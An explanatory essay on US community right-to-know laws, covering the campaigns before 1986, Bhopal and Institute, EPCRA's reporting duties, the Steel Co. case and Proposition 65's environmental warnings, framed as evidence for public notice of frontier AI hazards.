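# Community right-to-know laws for industrial hazards, and what they suggest for public notice of frontier AI hazards

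## Before 1986: why neighbors of a hazard need a different warning from customers

Community right-to-know laws require the owner of a dangerous facility or substance to disclose the hazard to the people exposed to it. Most of these laws don't restrict the hazard itself, so a company that files its reports on time may keep storing or releasing the same chemicals, within any limits other laws set. In the United States, the laws grew out of campaigns by workers and neighbors of chemical plants in the late 1970s. Congress adopted the approach in 1986, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

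Three American laws apply the idea on a large scale. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 (EPCRA) makes companies report hazardous chemicals to officials and, through them, to the public. It also created the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of the listed chemicals that each reporting facility releases in a year. Under the Clean Air Act, a facility that holds more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance must file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The plan's off-site consequence analysis estimates how far a release could reach and how many people live within that distance. California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that the state lists as causes of cancer or reproductive harm. It covers exposures from consumer products and in workplaces,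 as well as those through air, water and surroundings.

The record of these laws is relevant to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that develop them. Some of the harms feared from these models, such as an attack on a hospital's computers planned with a model's help, would fall on people who had no dealings with the developer. Many of those people may use AI products every day, but using their own chatbot carefully would not protect them from what a stranger does with another. Chemical plants provide four decades of evidence on what happens when the law requires the owner of a hazard to inform outsiders. It is much less certain how much of that evidence applies to AI, whose harms would not be concentrated around a particular site.

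### Customers and exposed non-users

A bottle of household bleach carries a warning against mixing it with other cleaners. The buyer can read the warning before buying or using the bleach, and can decide not to buy it or to use it with the window open. American product law follows that sequence. Courts treat an inadequate warning as a separate category of product defect, as Open Casebook's *Products Liability* explains, and they have allowed a seller who gives a proper warning to assume that the buyer will read and follow it. The economic case for liability also starts from the sale. Geistfeld's *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation* bases it on the same market failure that justifies making sellers pay for defective designs.

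People often confuse hazard, exposure and risk. A *hazard* is something that could cause harm, such as a bottle of bleach, which can burn the eyes and gives off chlorine gas when mixed with an acidic cleaner. *Exposure* is contact with the hazard, such as a splash in the eye or a breath of the gas. *Risk* is the chance and size of the harm given that contact, so it is small for a whiff of the gas in an airy kitchen and much larger for several minutes in a closed bathroom. A sealed bottle on a high shelf is still a hazard, even though it exposes nobody. The person who bought the bleach controls most of their exposure to it, but someone who lives beside a plant with a tank of chlorine has almost no control over theirs.

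An exposed non-user is a person who bears a hazard without buying or using the product or process that creates it. A product warning doesn't work for the plant's neighbor, who has no label to read, no purchase to decline, and no control over how carefully the operators run the plant. The neighbor could move away, but that means finding another home and perhaps another job, and a poor household may be unable to afford the move. Otherwise the neighbor can only act fast when something goes wrong, which requires some idea of what to do and an alarm that arrives within minutes.

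Courts had recognized part of this difference by the end of the 1960s. The California Supreme Court's *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969) was one of the first decisions to let a bystander recover under strict liability for a defective product. The court reasoned that buyers can inspect goods and choose reputable makers and sellers, while bystanders ordinarily can do neither and so, if anything, deserve greater protection. The ruling made it easier for bystanders to win damages after an injury, but it didn't give them any warning beforehand.

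### The campaigns that came first

According to the Public Interest Law Center's *Community Right to Know*, the air in Bridesburg, a Philadelphia neighborhood, held toxic chemicals that residents could neither see nor smell, and their cancer death rate was twice the national rate. That comparison does not establish that the chemicals caused the deaths. Residents had little means of investigating the cause, because they had no advance notice and did not know what they were breathing.

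Labor activists had already begun a national campaign for the right to know about chemicals at work. *Fighting Toxic Ignorance*, a 2025 history of that movement, describes how they found the allies they needed by showing that the chemicals also endangered people outside the factory. In 1979 a Philadelphia worker-safety group helped set up the Delaware Valley Toxics Coalition, which soon had more than forty member organizations, including environmental groups and neighborhood associations. In October 1980 Bill Kane, an auto workers' activist, brought a gas canister labeled only "X17" to a city council hearing and opened the valve. The canister held compressed air, but the council members didn't know that, and they scattered, pleading to know what they were inhaling. The committee voted for the coalition's bill, and in January 1981 Philadelphia became the first American city to give information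 rights to both workers and the general public.

Other places copied Philadelphia's ordinance. New Jersey passed a worker and community act in 1983, with help from the Philadelphia campaigners, and the Public Interest Law Center counts about 18 states and 30 local communities that enacted some kind of right-to-know law in the years after the ordinance. Chemical companies that sold nationwide disliked the differing rules. In November 1983, partly to override local rules, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued a single standard that required employers to label containers, provide safety data sheets and train staff. The standard covered only employees, so a year before Bhopal, people living near a plant still depended on whatever their own state or city had enacted.

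### Bhopal and Institute

Union Carbide India Limited, which the American Union Carbide Corporation controlled, ran a pesticide plant in the city of Bhopal. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reconstructs the night of 2 December 1984. About a ton of water got into a tank holding forty tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make the pesticide Sevin, and the mixture heated up. The scrubber meant to neutralize escaping gas had been off for three weeks, the refrigeration unit had no coolant, and the flare meant to burn off gas had been out of action for three months. At about one in the morning, a safety valve gave way.

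Most of Bhopal's million residents had gone to bed when gas leaked from the Union Carbide plant. The gas killed people mainly in the poor settlement next to the plant, and doctors did not know which gas they were dealing with. Union Carbide had no emergency plan for warning the plant's neighbors about leaks, although it had one at a similar plant in West Virginia, according to an earlier Amnesty International briefing. After the leak, the company also withheld information about the chemical's toxicity, which hampered treatment, according to Amnesty International's *Bhopal* (2024).

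Better disclosure might have saved many lives that night, but ignorance only partly explains the deaths. According to the magazine Chemistry World, the journalist Rajkumar Keswani had warned in the local press two years earlier that safety at the plant was lax, and had reported a leak in October 1982 that affected thousands of residents of a nearby slum. Local officials also knew of safety problems but, by Broughton's account, hesitated to make a struggling business pay for safety because they feared losing a large employer. In *The Bhopal disaster and the right to know*, Jasanoff (1988) argued for entitling more people to information and obliging more parties to provide it. She also concluded that knowledge means little without the power to take preventive action.

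Published death tolls range from about 3,800, an estimate of immediate deaths, to more than 22,000. Amnesty International believes that as many as 10,000 people died within three days, and its total of more than 22,000 includes people who died from the exposure years later. Official counts also differ. Chemistry World reports 5,295 deaths in official records and 15,248 on a state commissioner's list up to 1997. It also reports an estimate by survivors' organizations of 22,872 deaths up to 2010.

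The death tolls differ partly because they cover different lengths of time, but more because of how deaths were classified. *Curative Petition in the Supreme Court*, a page from the survivors' campaign, attributes the drop from 15,248 to 5,295 to the commissioner's later decision to reclassify some 10,000 deaths as injuries. Researchers also lost track of many exposed people who fled the city and never came back. Money was at stake in the dispute because the original settlement assumed 3,000 deaths, according to Down To Earth's *Bhopal gas leak*.

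Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia. After Bhopal it halted work with the chemical there for five months, spent about $5 million on safety measures, and declared that a similar disaster could not happen at the plant. On Sunday 11 August 1985, at 9:24 in the morning, a reactor there expelled about 3,800 pounds of material, including a solvent and some aldicarb oxime, a pesticide ingredient. Coppock, in *Communicating Corporate Disaster*, sets out the next half hour:

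- Within a minute the plant's internal alarm sounded.
- The shift supervisor ran a computer model of the cloud. He did not know what had escaped, so he entered methyl isocyanate as a stand-in, and the model predicted that the cloud would stay on the site.
- At 9:35 the company told the county about a release of unidentified material, with no suggestion that anyone outside needed to act.
- At about ten the county sounded its public siren. By then the cloud had crossed the plant boundary toward nearby homes.

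Hospitals treated 134 people and admitted 28, six of them employees. Nobody died. The plant had a warning plan, and the accident came eight months after Bhopal, with the national press watching, yet a local canvass found that the sirens had failed to warn most residents. The plant physician also told hospitals that aldicarb oxime was a very minor irritant, although a company memo to Congress the year before had placed it in the most toxic of four classes.

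Institute's residents also lacked informal channels to the plant. Most were Black, and the company had not hired Black workers until a few years earlier. Coppock observes that, unlike people living beside other chemical plants, they had no neighbors on the payroll who could speak for the company. This also meant they had no neighbors to ask about what went on inside.

The two accidents strengthened demands that unions and residents were already making. EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program* describes growing demands for information on chemicals released "beyond the fence line." Congress responded by passing EPCRA in October 1986. EPA's *EPCRA Milestones Through the Years (Text Version)* calls it the first community right-to-know law, but it was only the first federal one, since Philadelphia and New Jersey already had such laws.

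### Two reasons for a right to know

The State of New Jersey's *Worker and Community Right to Know Act* (1983) opens with legislative findings that contain both of the main reasons for giving the public information about hazardous substances. One reason is that disclosure makes people safer. The legislators found that people who know which substances are around them, and what the early symptoms of exposure look like, can often detect the effects and reduce them. Police, firefighters and health officials need the same facts to plan for emergencies. EPA later added that published data also improve safety indirectly, by helping citizens hold companies accountable, which leads companies to manage their chemicals better.

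The other answer is that people are entitled to the facts about risks that others impose on them, whether or not the facts help. The legislators declared that everyone has "an inherent right to know" about all the dangers in their lives and work. They immediately tied that right to decisions about jobs and living conditions, so even this argument was partly about usefulness. They also thought that unfamiliarity with the chemicals was making public concern needlessly worse. A campaigner who hoped disclosure would rouse the neighbors and a manager who hoped it would calm them could both have supported the bill.

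As long as disclosure makes residents safer, nobody has to choose between safety and entitlement as reasons for it. The choice matters if residents ignore the notices, or if the same facts would help someone attack a plant. Someone who cares only about safety should then be willing to change or drop the notice, while someone who believes residents are entitled to the facts will want a reason strong enough to outweigh that entitlement. Entitlement does not justify a useless notice, however, because residents have not been given the facts if they cannot find or understand the filing that contains them.

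Another objection is that both reasons justify too little, since a resident may learn everything about a plant and still have no say in how it runs. Some New Jersey campaigners came to agree. Jeffrey's *HELP in New Jersey* describes a coalition that from 1987 sought to move from a right to know to a right to act, through a bill that would give workers and residents a part in decisions about hazards.

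### Four tests of a notice

Whether a right-to-know law works depends on what one expects of it. Four questions cover most of those expectations.

1. **Did the notice reach the people exposed?** At Institute the siren did not reach most of them.
2. **Did they understand it?** A list of chemicals identifies hazards. It leaves a reader to guess at the exposure and the risk.
3. **Could they act on it?** Readers of Keswani's articles in Bhopal had a warning, but they had no power over the plant and many had nowhere else to live.
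4. **Did the source of the hazard change?** A week after the Institute leak, Union Carbide's president faced about 350 people at an emotional public meeting and promised improvements in emissions. Coppock reports a 30 percent reduction by the following year.

Whether a notice reaches people and whether they understand it matter on either rationale. Whether they could act on it, and whether the plant changed, matter mainly for the claim that disclosure makes people safer. A plant may also change when hardly any of its neighbors have read a notice, because an intermediary (a journalist, campaign group, investor, official or researcher) has used the disclosed data to put pressure on it. A survey showing that residents know nothing about the plant next door is therefore evidence that the law has failed to inform them, but it does not prove that the law has had no effect on the plant.

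## 1986: what the federal right-to-know act makes companies report

Like most right-to-know laws, EPCRA sets no limit on any chemical. Companies send most of their reports to state and local officials, who must let the public read them, but very little of the information goes to residents automatically. A neighbor, or an intermediary such as a local reporter, has to know that a record exists and then ask for it or look it up.

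The reports a company files depend on the chemicals it has. The text of the act, in U.S. Code's *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know*, uses three overlapping groups:

- *Extremely hazardous substances* can harm people after a short exposure. EPA names them in a list, and they trigger the duty to plan for accidents.
- *Hazardous chemicals* include almost anything for which workplace safety rules require a safety data sheet, a document that describes a chemical's properties and health effects. EPA publishes no list of them.
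- *Toxic chemicals* are the listed substances in the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). EPA may add a chemical because it causes cancer, birth defects or other lasting illness, because frequent releases could make people ill beyond the fence, or because it damages the environment.

The inventory rules exempt food, medicines, household products, routine farm use, and chemicals under expert supervision in laboratories and hospitals. Chemicals in transit are also exempt unless they leak, so the inventories do not cover a tank car on the railway behind a house.

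A hypothetical plant shows how the duties fit together. It employs 40 people at the edge of a town and makes floor coatings. It keeps up to 40,000 pounds of toluene, a flammable solvent, and blends 200,000 pounds a year into its products. It also keeps 6,000 pounds of acetone for cleaning equipment. In January it starts making a product that needs isophorone diisocyanate, a liquid whose vapor can injure the lungs. A new tank holds 4,000 pounds of it, and the plant will use 20,000 pounds a year.

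### The committee that receives the reports

The governor of each state appoints a state emergency response commission, which divides the state into districts and appoints a local emergency planning committee (LEPC) for each one. Each committee must include elected officials, police, firefighters, health workers, journalists, community groups and plant owners. It writes an emergency plan and reviews it every year. The plan identifies the plants and the routes used to transport dangerous substances, and lays out how officials will detect a release, warn the public and evacuate people.

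The committee also handles residents' requests for information, holds public meetings on the plan and responds to comments. A company must promptly give the committee any information it needs for the plan, and the committee can sue a company that refuses. The act doesn't give the committee power to make a company store less or move a tank, and it doesn't guarantee the committee a budget. The committee must work out what resources it needs and recommend ways to get them. Some committees later became inactive, which left residents without the office that was supposed to answer their requests.

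### January: a new chemical arrives

Each extremely hazardous substance has a *threshold planning quantity* of between 1 and 10,000 pounds on site at any one time, according to J. J. Keller's *Chemicals and reporting thresholds*. EPA raised the threshold for isophorone diisocyanate from 100 to 500 pounds in 2003, according to its *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (Non-Section 313) Regulations and Amendments*. The plant has 4,000 pounds, so under section 302 it has 60 days to tell the state commission and the LEPC that the planning rules cover it. Under section 303 it names an employee to work with the LEPC. Splitting the liquid among small drums would not exempt the plant, because the regulation in Lexaris' *40 CFR Part 355* makes a plant count the substance in all its containers and mixtures, except mixtures that contain one percent or less of it.

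Section 311 requires the plant to make a second filing within three months, sending a safety data sheet for the isocyanate, or a list that includes it, to the LEPC, the state commission and the local fire department. eCFR's *Hazardous Chemical Reporting*, the federal regulations as they stood in August 2026, sets the threshold at 10,000 pounds for most hazardous chemicals and at 500 pounds or the planning quantity, whichever is lower, for extremely hazardous substances. The company files once and sends a revision only if it discovers significant new information.

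The plant's 6,000 pounds of acetone are below the threshold, so it doesn't have to report the chemical. The LEPC can still request the safety data sheet for acetone, because no minimum quantity applies to its requests, and the plant then has 30 days to send it. Any resident can write to the LEPC for a safety data sheet, and if the LEPC doesn't have the sheet, it must get it from the company. In practice this helps only residents who already suspect that the plant has acetone.

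### March: the yearly inventory

Section 312 requires companies to file, by March 1 each year, an inventory of the hazardous chemicals on site during the previous calendar year, with the same thresholds and three recipients. The federal minimum is a Tier I form, which totals the chemicals by type of hazard and gives their general location. A Tier II form names each chemical and gives its quantity, container, storage conditions and location. Some states require Tier II every year, and in the others the commission, the LEPC or the fire department can demand it.

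The coatings plant's March form lists toluene but not the isocyanate, which arrived only in January. The isocyanate first appears on the form due the following March, more than thirteen months after delivery. Firefighters will have had the data sheet since April, but a resident relying on the inventory would not know about the new tank until then.

The quantities are also approximate. The plant reports its toluene with a code for 25,000 to 49,999 pounds and will report the isocyanate with a code for 1,000 to 4,999. One code near the top of the scale covers 1 million to just under 10 million pounds. These ranges give firefighters a rough idea of the hazard, but a neighbor could not tell from them that a stock had doubled if it stayed within the same range.

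Anyone may write to the state commission or the LEPC for Tier II information about a particular plant, and the officials must respond within 45 days. They must provide any information they have, and obtain what they lack from the company if the chemical is stored in amounts above 10,000 pounds. For smaller amounts, the person asking must explain a general need for the information, and the officials may refuse to ask the company for it. In a state that collects only Tier I forms, the neighbor could require the officials to get details of the toluene but would depend on their discretion for the isocyanate.

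The inventory rules changed again in 2026. According to Sidley's *EPA + OSHA* (2026), a rule in force since August 21 matches EPA's hazard categories to the current workplace standard. Companies must use the new categories from January 1, 2028, and the first reports that include them are due that March.

### June: a spill

Section 304 of the act requires companies to report a release immediately if it exceeds the substance's *reportable quantity*, which ranges from 1 to 5,000 pounds in 24 hours. EPA set that quantity at 500 pounds for isophorone diisocyanate in 2006, so a plant would have to report 600 pounds running through a storm drain into a stream outside the site, but not 400 pounds. Companies also don't have to report releases that expose only people on the site. Since 2019 EPA has also exempted air emissions from animal waste on farms. A federal court sent that exemption back to the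 agency in 2022 but left it in place.

The plant must report a release at once to the LEPC's emergency coordinator and the state commission. It must identify the chemical, estimate the amount, say when and where the release happened, describe the health risks and recommend precautions, including evacuation. The act requires these details only "to the extent known", so a company that had not yet identified a leak could still lawfully make a first call as vague as Union Carbide's at Institute.

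The act does not require the company to contact residents. Any siren, phone alert or knock on the door depends on the LEPC's plan and on the officials who carry it out. Section 305 ordered EPA to review public alert systems and study the feasibility of detectors at plant boundaries, but the act did not require plants to install either. In 2018 Congress added a warning for water suppliers. The state commission must notify the state's drinking-water agency of a reportable release, and the agency must alert any community water system whose source the release affects.

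As soon as practicable, the company must follow the call with a written notice that updates the facts and describes its response. The public can read this notice, but it arrives too late to help anyone decide whether to leave home.

### July: the Toxics Release Inventory

The TRI form, which covers the previous year, is due to EPA and the state by July 1. Section 313 applies to facilities in the listed industries with at least ten full-time employees. In general, a facility reports a toxic chemical if it manufactured or processed more than 25,000 pounds of it during the year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way, such as cleaning. These thresholds apply to the total amount of a chemical that passes through the plant in a year, whereas the inventory thresholds apply to the amount on site at one time.

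*The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA)* (Schierow, 2009) describes how the inventory has grown since 1986. Congress began with 313 chemicals and categories and covered only manufacturers. EPA later added roughly 350 chemicals and, in 1997, seven more industrial categories, including some mines and electric utilities. It also adjusted the thresholds for some classes of chemicals.

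For each chemical, the company reports how it treats its waste and how much of the chemical enters the air, water and land in a year. A senior official certifies the report. The figures may be estimates, since section 313 lets companies use data they already have and requires no new monitoring. Residents also cannot learn from an annual total how much of the chemical reached their street, or whether it escaped steadily or in a single afternoon.

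The coatings plant files a TRI form for toluene because it processes 200,000 pounds of it. It processes only 20,000 pounds of isocyanate, which is below the threshold, so it files no form for that chemical, even after the June spill. A neighbor who looked up the plant in the TRI would find the toluene but not the isocyanate that ran into the stream.

Anyone can consult the TRI without asking an official, because Congress told EPA to put the data in a database that people could reach by "computer telecommunication". The act's list of intended users includes researchers, government agencies and citizens living near the plants. Congress therefore expected intermediaries to use the figures, and many claims that publication reduced releases depend on what those intermediaries did.

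### What a company may withhold

Under section 322, a company may replace a chemical's name with a general class in its inventory, data sheets, TRI form or planning information. It must show that it has kept the name confidential, that no other law requires disclosure, that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position, and that rivals could not easily identify the chemical by reverse engineering. It sends EPA the real name with its reasons. Anyone can ask EPA to release the name, and a company that makes a frivolous secrecy claim faces a $25,000 penalty.

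A company can claim trade-secret protection only for a chemical's identity, and it cannot do so in its notice of a spill. State officials must give the health effects of a hazardous chemical to anyone who asks, even when its name is secret. So that doctors are not left uninformed, as they were at Bhopal, section 323 requires a company to immediately give the chemical's name to a doctor or nurse treating an exposed patient in an emergency. Outside an emergency, a health professional must first state the need in writing and sign a confidentiality agreement.

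A company can more easily conceal where in the plant it keeps a particular chemical. If it asks officials to withhold the location, they must do so, and the company doesn't have to give a reason. The fire department still receives the location.

### What the neighbor would see

Section 324 opens most of these records to the public during normal working hours, at places that officials choose. Once a year the LEPC must publish a notice in local newspapers saying that the emergency plan, data sheets and inventory forms are available and where to read them. The notice does not have to name a plant or a chemical. The neighbor of the coatings plant would find the year's records as follows.

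| Record | Who receives it from the plant | How the neighbor gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that planning rules apply (302) | State commission and LEPC | Section 324 does not include it |
| Emergency plan (303) | Nobody; the LEPC writes it | Reads it at the designated place |
| Safety data sheet (311) | State commission, LEPC, fire department | Writes to the LEPC |
| Yearly inventory (312) | State commission, LEPC, fire department | Writes to the LEPC or state commission |
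| First call about the spill (304) | LEPC coordinator and state commission | Hears of it only if officials issue an alert |
| Written follow-up on the spill (304) | LEPC and state commission | Reads it at the designated place |
| TRI form for toluene (313) | EPA and the state | Looks it up in EPA's database |

The neighbor might see the newspaper notice and could search for the plant's toluene releases without making a request. The neighbor would have to write a letter or visit in person to learn about the isocyanate, unless the spill led officials to raise an alarm.

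There is a reasonable case for sending the records to officials first. Firefighters need to know where a chemical is before they enter a building, and most households would have little use for data sheets. That argument is weaker for the basic facts a neighbor would need in an accident, such as which alarm to listen for and whether to leave or stay indoors. The act requires the LEPC to plan how to warn people but does not require anyone to deliver the plan to their homes.

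### Fines and citizen suits

EPA can fine a company up to $25,000 for each failure to file an inventory or TRI form and up to $10,000 for a missing data sheet, with each day counting as a separate violation. Repeated failures to report a release can bring fines of up to $75,000 a day. The act set these civil maximums, and inflation adjustments have since raised them. A person who knowingly and willfully fails to report a release can go to prison for up to two years.

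Residents can also sue, but only over certain failures. EPA's *Chapter 10. EPCRA Section 326* (2022) lists a missing data sheet, inventory form, TRI form or written follow-up as grounds for suing a company. It does not list failure to make the first emergency call, the notice that matters most during a toxic release. Residents also cannot sue an LEPC under the listed grounds. If the committee ignores a Tier II request, a resident can send the same request to the state commission and sue if it does not respond within 120 days.

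Before suing a company, a resident must give EPA, the state and the company 60 days' notice. The suit cannot proceed if EPA is already diligently pursuing the same violation. The waiting period gives officials time to act, but it also lets the company file its missing forms.

### Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment

In 1995 an environmental group, Citizens for a Better Environment, notified the Chicago Steel and Pickling Company that it had not filed inventory or TRI forms since 1988, the first year they were due. The group was right, and the company then filed all the overdue forms. EPA chose not to bring a case. When the 60-day notice period ended, the group sued. It said its members lived in or visited the area near the plant and used the reports to learn about releases, prepare for accidents and press for reductions.

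Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the act allowed a suit after a company had filed its overdue reports. Environmental Law Reporter's *Atlantic States Legal Foundation v. United Musical Instruments, U.S.A., Inc* (1995) summarizes a Sixth Circuit decision that it did not. The Seventh Circuit let the Chicago group proceed because it held that the right to sue covered late filing as well as failure to file, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Citizens for a Better Environment v. Steel Co* (1996).

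In March 1998 the U.S. Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without settling what the act meant. To have *standing*, the constitutional right to bring a case in federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. The justices did not decide whether missing information counts as an injury. They held that, even if it did, nothing the group requested would repair it:

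- A declaration that the company had broken the law would achieve nothing, because nobody disputed it.
- Civil penalties would go to the U.S. Treasury, so they would not compensate the group.
- Repayment of the costs of suing could not create a right to sue.
- Inspections and copies of the company's compliance reports could only prevent future violations, and the group had not alleged that any were likely.

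All nine justices agreed that the suit should fail, but they disagreed about why. Justice Stevens would have held that the act did not authorize suits over wholly past violations, which would have avoided the constitutional question. In his view, punishing a violator and deterring others can remedy an injury even when the victim receives no money. He also questioned why a token payment to the group would matter when a large fine paid to the Treasury would not.

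The majority was right that no order could give residents the information on time. But its rule weakens the incentive to report promptly, because a company can skip its reports for years, file them when a notice arrives and avoid a citizen suit over the delay. EPA can still fine the company, but only if the agency chooses to spend resources on the case. The group that found the violation must also pay for finding it. Stevens warned that the same reasoning would prevent state and local governments from suing over past violations.

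The title of a 1999 law review note on the case, *Environmental Law-A Citizen Suit Under EPCRA is No Longer a Threat*, goes too far. Residents can still seek an order against a company whose violation is continuing or about to happen. In Chicago, the threat of a suit led the company to file seven years of overdue forms. The Supreme Court was also more receptive to deterrence in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), where, as Healy explains, it did not apply the narrow view of remedies from *Steel Co.* That decision helps plaintiffs who sue while violations are continuing, but it does not revive suits over violations that ended before the case began.

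Congress could try to restore such suits by giving plaintiffs part of the penalty, since the majority acknowledged that payments to the group might count as a remedy. Soon after the decision, *EPCRA Citizen Suits After Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (Hecker, 1998) examined how Congress might respond. As of November 2020, the U.S. Code showed no amendment to the citizen-suit section since 1986.

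## 1986 onward: how Proposition 65 warns people exposed through their surroundings

California voters approved Proposition 65 in November 1986, the month after Congress passed EPCRA. Under EPCRA, neighbors usually have to ask for a plant's records, but Proposition 65 requires a business to warn people before exposing them to a listed chemical. It requires no warning if nobody is exposed, whereas EPCRA applies to chemicals that a company stores, spills or releases, whether or not they reach anyone.

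### The list, the ban and the warning

The law's text, in the California Health and Safety Code's *Safe Drinking Water And Toxic Enforcement Act Of 1986* (2010), begins with a ban and a duty that both depend on a list of chemicals the state knows to cause cancer or reproductive harm. The state must publish the list and update it at least once a year. It has about 900 chemicals, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 2577* (2026), an analysis of a bill to amend the law.

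*Amendments to California's Proposition 65* (Haffner, 2018) describes four ways a chemical can be added to the list. A state labor law brings in chemicals that the World Health Organization's cancer agency has identified as causes of cancer, along with some that federal workplace rules cover. Two committees of scientists can add a chemical after reviewing the evidence themselves. The state can also add a chemical based on a formal finding by a body that the committees consider authoritative, such as EPA. Finally, it can add a chemical when a government agency has required a cancer or reproductive warning for it.

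Starting twenty months after a chemical is listed, businesses may not knowingly release it into drinking water sources, or onto land from which it will probably reach them. A business is exempt if it can show that no significant amount would enter the water and that the release complies with every other law. Unlike most right-to-know laws, this part of Proposition 65 limits the hazard itself. It doesn't cover air, so a plant may vent a listed chemical over a neighborhood if it stays within the limits of other laws and warns the people who will breathe it.

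The duty to warn begins twelve months after a chemical is listed. It applies to businesses with at least ten employees that "knowingly and intentionally" expose someone to the chemical. Haffner explains that the business only has to know that the exposure is happening, not that it is unlawful. An accident without negligence is not a violation. The duty therefore suits a chemical that a plant releases every day much better than one that escapes when a tank bursts.

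The law also exempts government bodies and public water systems, so people who live beside a city's incinerator may get no warning of an exposure that a private owner would have to disclose.

### Customers, workers and everyone else

The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) writes the detailed rules. OEHHA's *Clear and Reasonable Warnings* divides exposures into three types:

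- A *consumer product exposure* comes from buying, storing or using a product, or from eating food.
- An *occupational exposure* happens to employees at their place of work. Employers can generally meet the duty by following the existing federal or state rules on workplace chemicals.
- An *environmental exposure* is any other contact, such as breathing outdoor air or touching contaminated soil.

The environmental category includes many people besides a plant's neighbors. For example, the California Code of Regulations' *Enclosed Parking Facility Exposure Warnings* prescribes a 20-inch-square sign at each public entrance to a parking garage. A driver who reads the sign can park somewhere else much more easily than a neighbor can move away from a plant.

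Most Proposition 65 warnings and lawsuits concern products, so the law only partly addresses residents. *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, counts more than 2,600 notices of violation from private enforcers so far that year, mainly against food, personal care and clothing companies. Food and supplements accounted for 70 percent of notices in the second quarter, according to *CA Proposition 65* (2026), a summary by the testing company Bureau Veritas. They also made up 56 percent of settlements and judgments in the third quarter of 2025, according to the company's *CA Proposition 65* (2025).

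Recent changes to the rules have also focused on products. OEHHA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2023) proposed more informative product labels and left the environmental rules alone. OEHHA's *Proposed Draft Regulatory Text for Pre-Regulatory Public Workshop* (2026) would correct a cross-reference in the rule on environmental warnings but would not change how businesses deliver them. The Assembly's analysis of AB 2577 describes the law's purpose only in terms of consumers and products.

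### How a warning reaches a neighborhood

A business can give an environmental exposure warning by any of three approved methods. The *affected area* is where exposure is high enough to require a warning.

| Method | Where it goes | How often | Map of the affected area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in letters of at least 72-point type, about an inch high | All public entrances to an indoor space, or to an outdoor space with clearly defined entrances | No interval set | Not required |
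| Notice by mail, electronic message or other delivery | Each occupant of the affected area | At least every three months | Required |
| Newspaper notice of at least a quarter page | Main or local news section of the area's largest newspaper, and any electronic edition | At least every three months | Required |

An ordinary neighborhood has no entrances where a plant could post a sign, so a plant that exposes the residents would normally write to households or buy newspaper space. Either notice must identify at least one source of the exposure. The notice's map can show a whole community, while a floor plan may be enough for an exposure inside a building, according to OEHHA's *Proposition 65 Clear and Reasonable Warnings* (2017). The rules also require translations in some cases. For instance, if a newspaper in another language circulates in the area, a company using the newspaper method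 must also publish the warning in that newspaper.

Under a separate rule, landlords can warn tenants by email or by a letter addressed to each adult they know lives there, as OEHHA explained when it revised the methods in 2018.

Every environmental warning must be conspicuous enough that an ordinary person is likely to see, read and understand it in the course of daily life. Delivering the warning to each home could plausibly meet that standard, but a quarter-page newspaper notice seems unlikely to meet it for households that don't read a newspaper. A company may still choose the newspaper and send nothing to the homes on its map.

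The standard warning has a yellow triangle with an exclamation point, the word "WARNING" and a set text. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Environmental Exposure Warnings*, the text begins "Entering this area can expose you to" and names at least one chemical and its source. It then says the chemical is known to the state to cause cancer or reproductive harm, such as birth defects, and gives the address of a state website. Industrial petroleum plants have their own wording, but the California Code of Regulations' *Petroleum Products Warnings (Environmental Exposures)* lets them choose from the same three methods.

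The phrase "entering this area" makes sense at the door of a garage but is odd in a notice to people in their own homes. A company using the standard text may add only details about the source and advice on reducing exposure. Residents therefore learn about the hazard and the exposure, but not the size of the risk.

These methods are optional, but a business that follows them is safe from a claim that its warning was unclear, while one that uses its own method may have to defend it in court. Haffner describes a food industry system that used general signs in shops and newspaper advertisements to direct customers to a toll-free number. A California appeals court rejected the system, reasoning that an invitation to ask about possible warnings is not a warning about a specific product. By that reasoning, the yearly newspaper notice under EPCRA would not be a warning either, since it only has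 to tell residents where to read the records.

### Two thresholds

A business doesn't have to warn if it can show that the exposure is low enough. The test depends on whether the chemical causes cancer or reproductive harm, and exposure to a chemical that causes both must pass both tests.

The statute exempts exposures to carcinogens that pose "no significant risk" but does not define the phrase. OEHHA explains that the state defined it by regulation as no more than one excess case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed daily over a lifetime.

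For chemicals that cause reproductive harm, the exposure must have no observable effect even at 1,000 times its level. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Assessment*, scientists find the highest dose that produced no observable reproductive effect and divide it by 1,000. If a chemical has several reproductive effects, they use the one that appears at the lowest dose.

OEHHA publishes the results as *safe harbor levels*, the daily exposures below which the law requires no warning. It had set more than 300 by 2017, but many listed chemicals have none. A business that wants to rely on the exemption for one of those chemicals must work out the threshold as well as the exposure.

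### Benzene at the fence

Benzene is a flammable liquid that evaporates quickly and can cause leukemia. The current safe harbor level for inhaling it is 13 micrograms a day for cancer, according to OEHHA's *Benzene*. (A microgram is a millionth of a gram.) OEHHA's *No Significant Risk Levels (NSRLs)* bases that figure on a cancer potency of 0.054, which is the estimated extra lifetime risk for each milligram inhaled per kilogram of body weight per day. For a person who weighs 70 kilograms, the dose that produces a risk of one in 100,000 is:

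0.00001 × 70 ÷ 0.054 = 0.013 milligrams, or 13 micrograms, a day

To find the matching concentration in the air, the California Code of Regulations' *Level of Exposure to Chemicals Causing Cancer* assumes that residents breathe 20 cubic meters of air a day for 70 years:

13 micrograms ÷ 20 cubic meters = 0.65 micrograms per cubic meter

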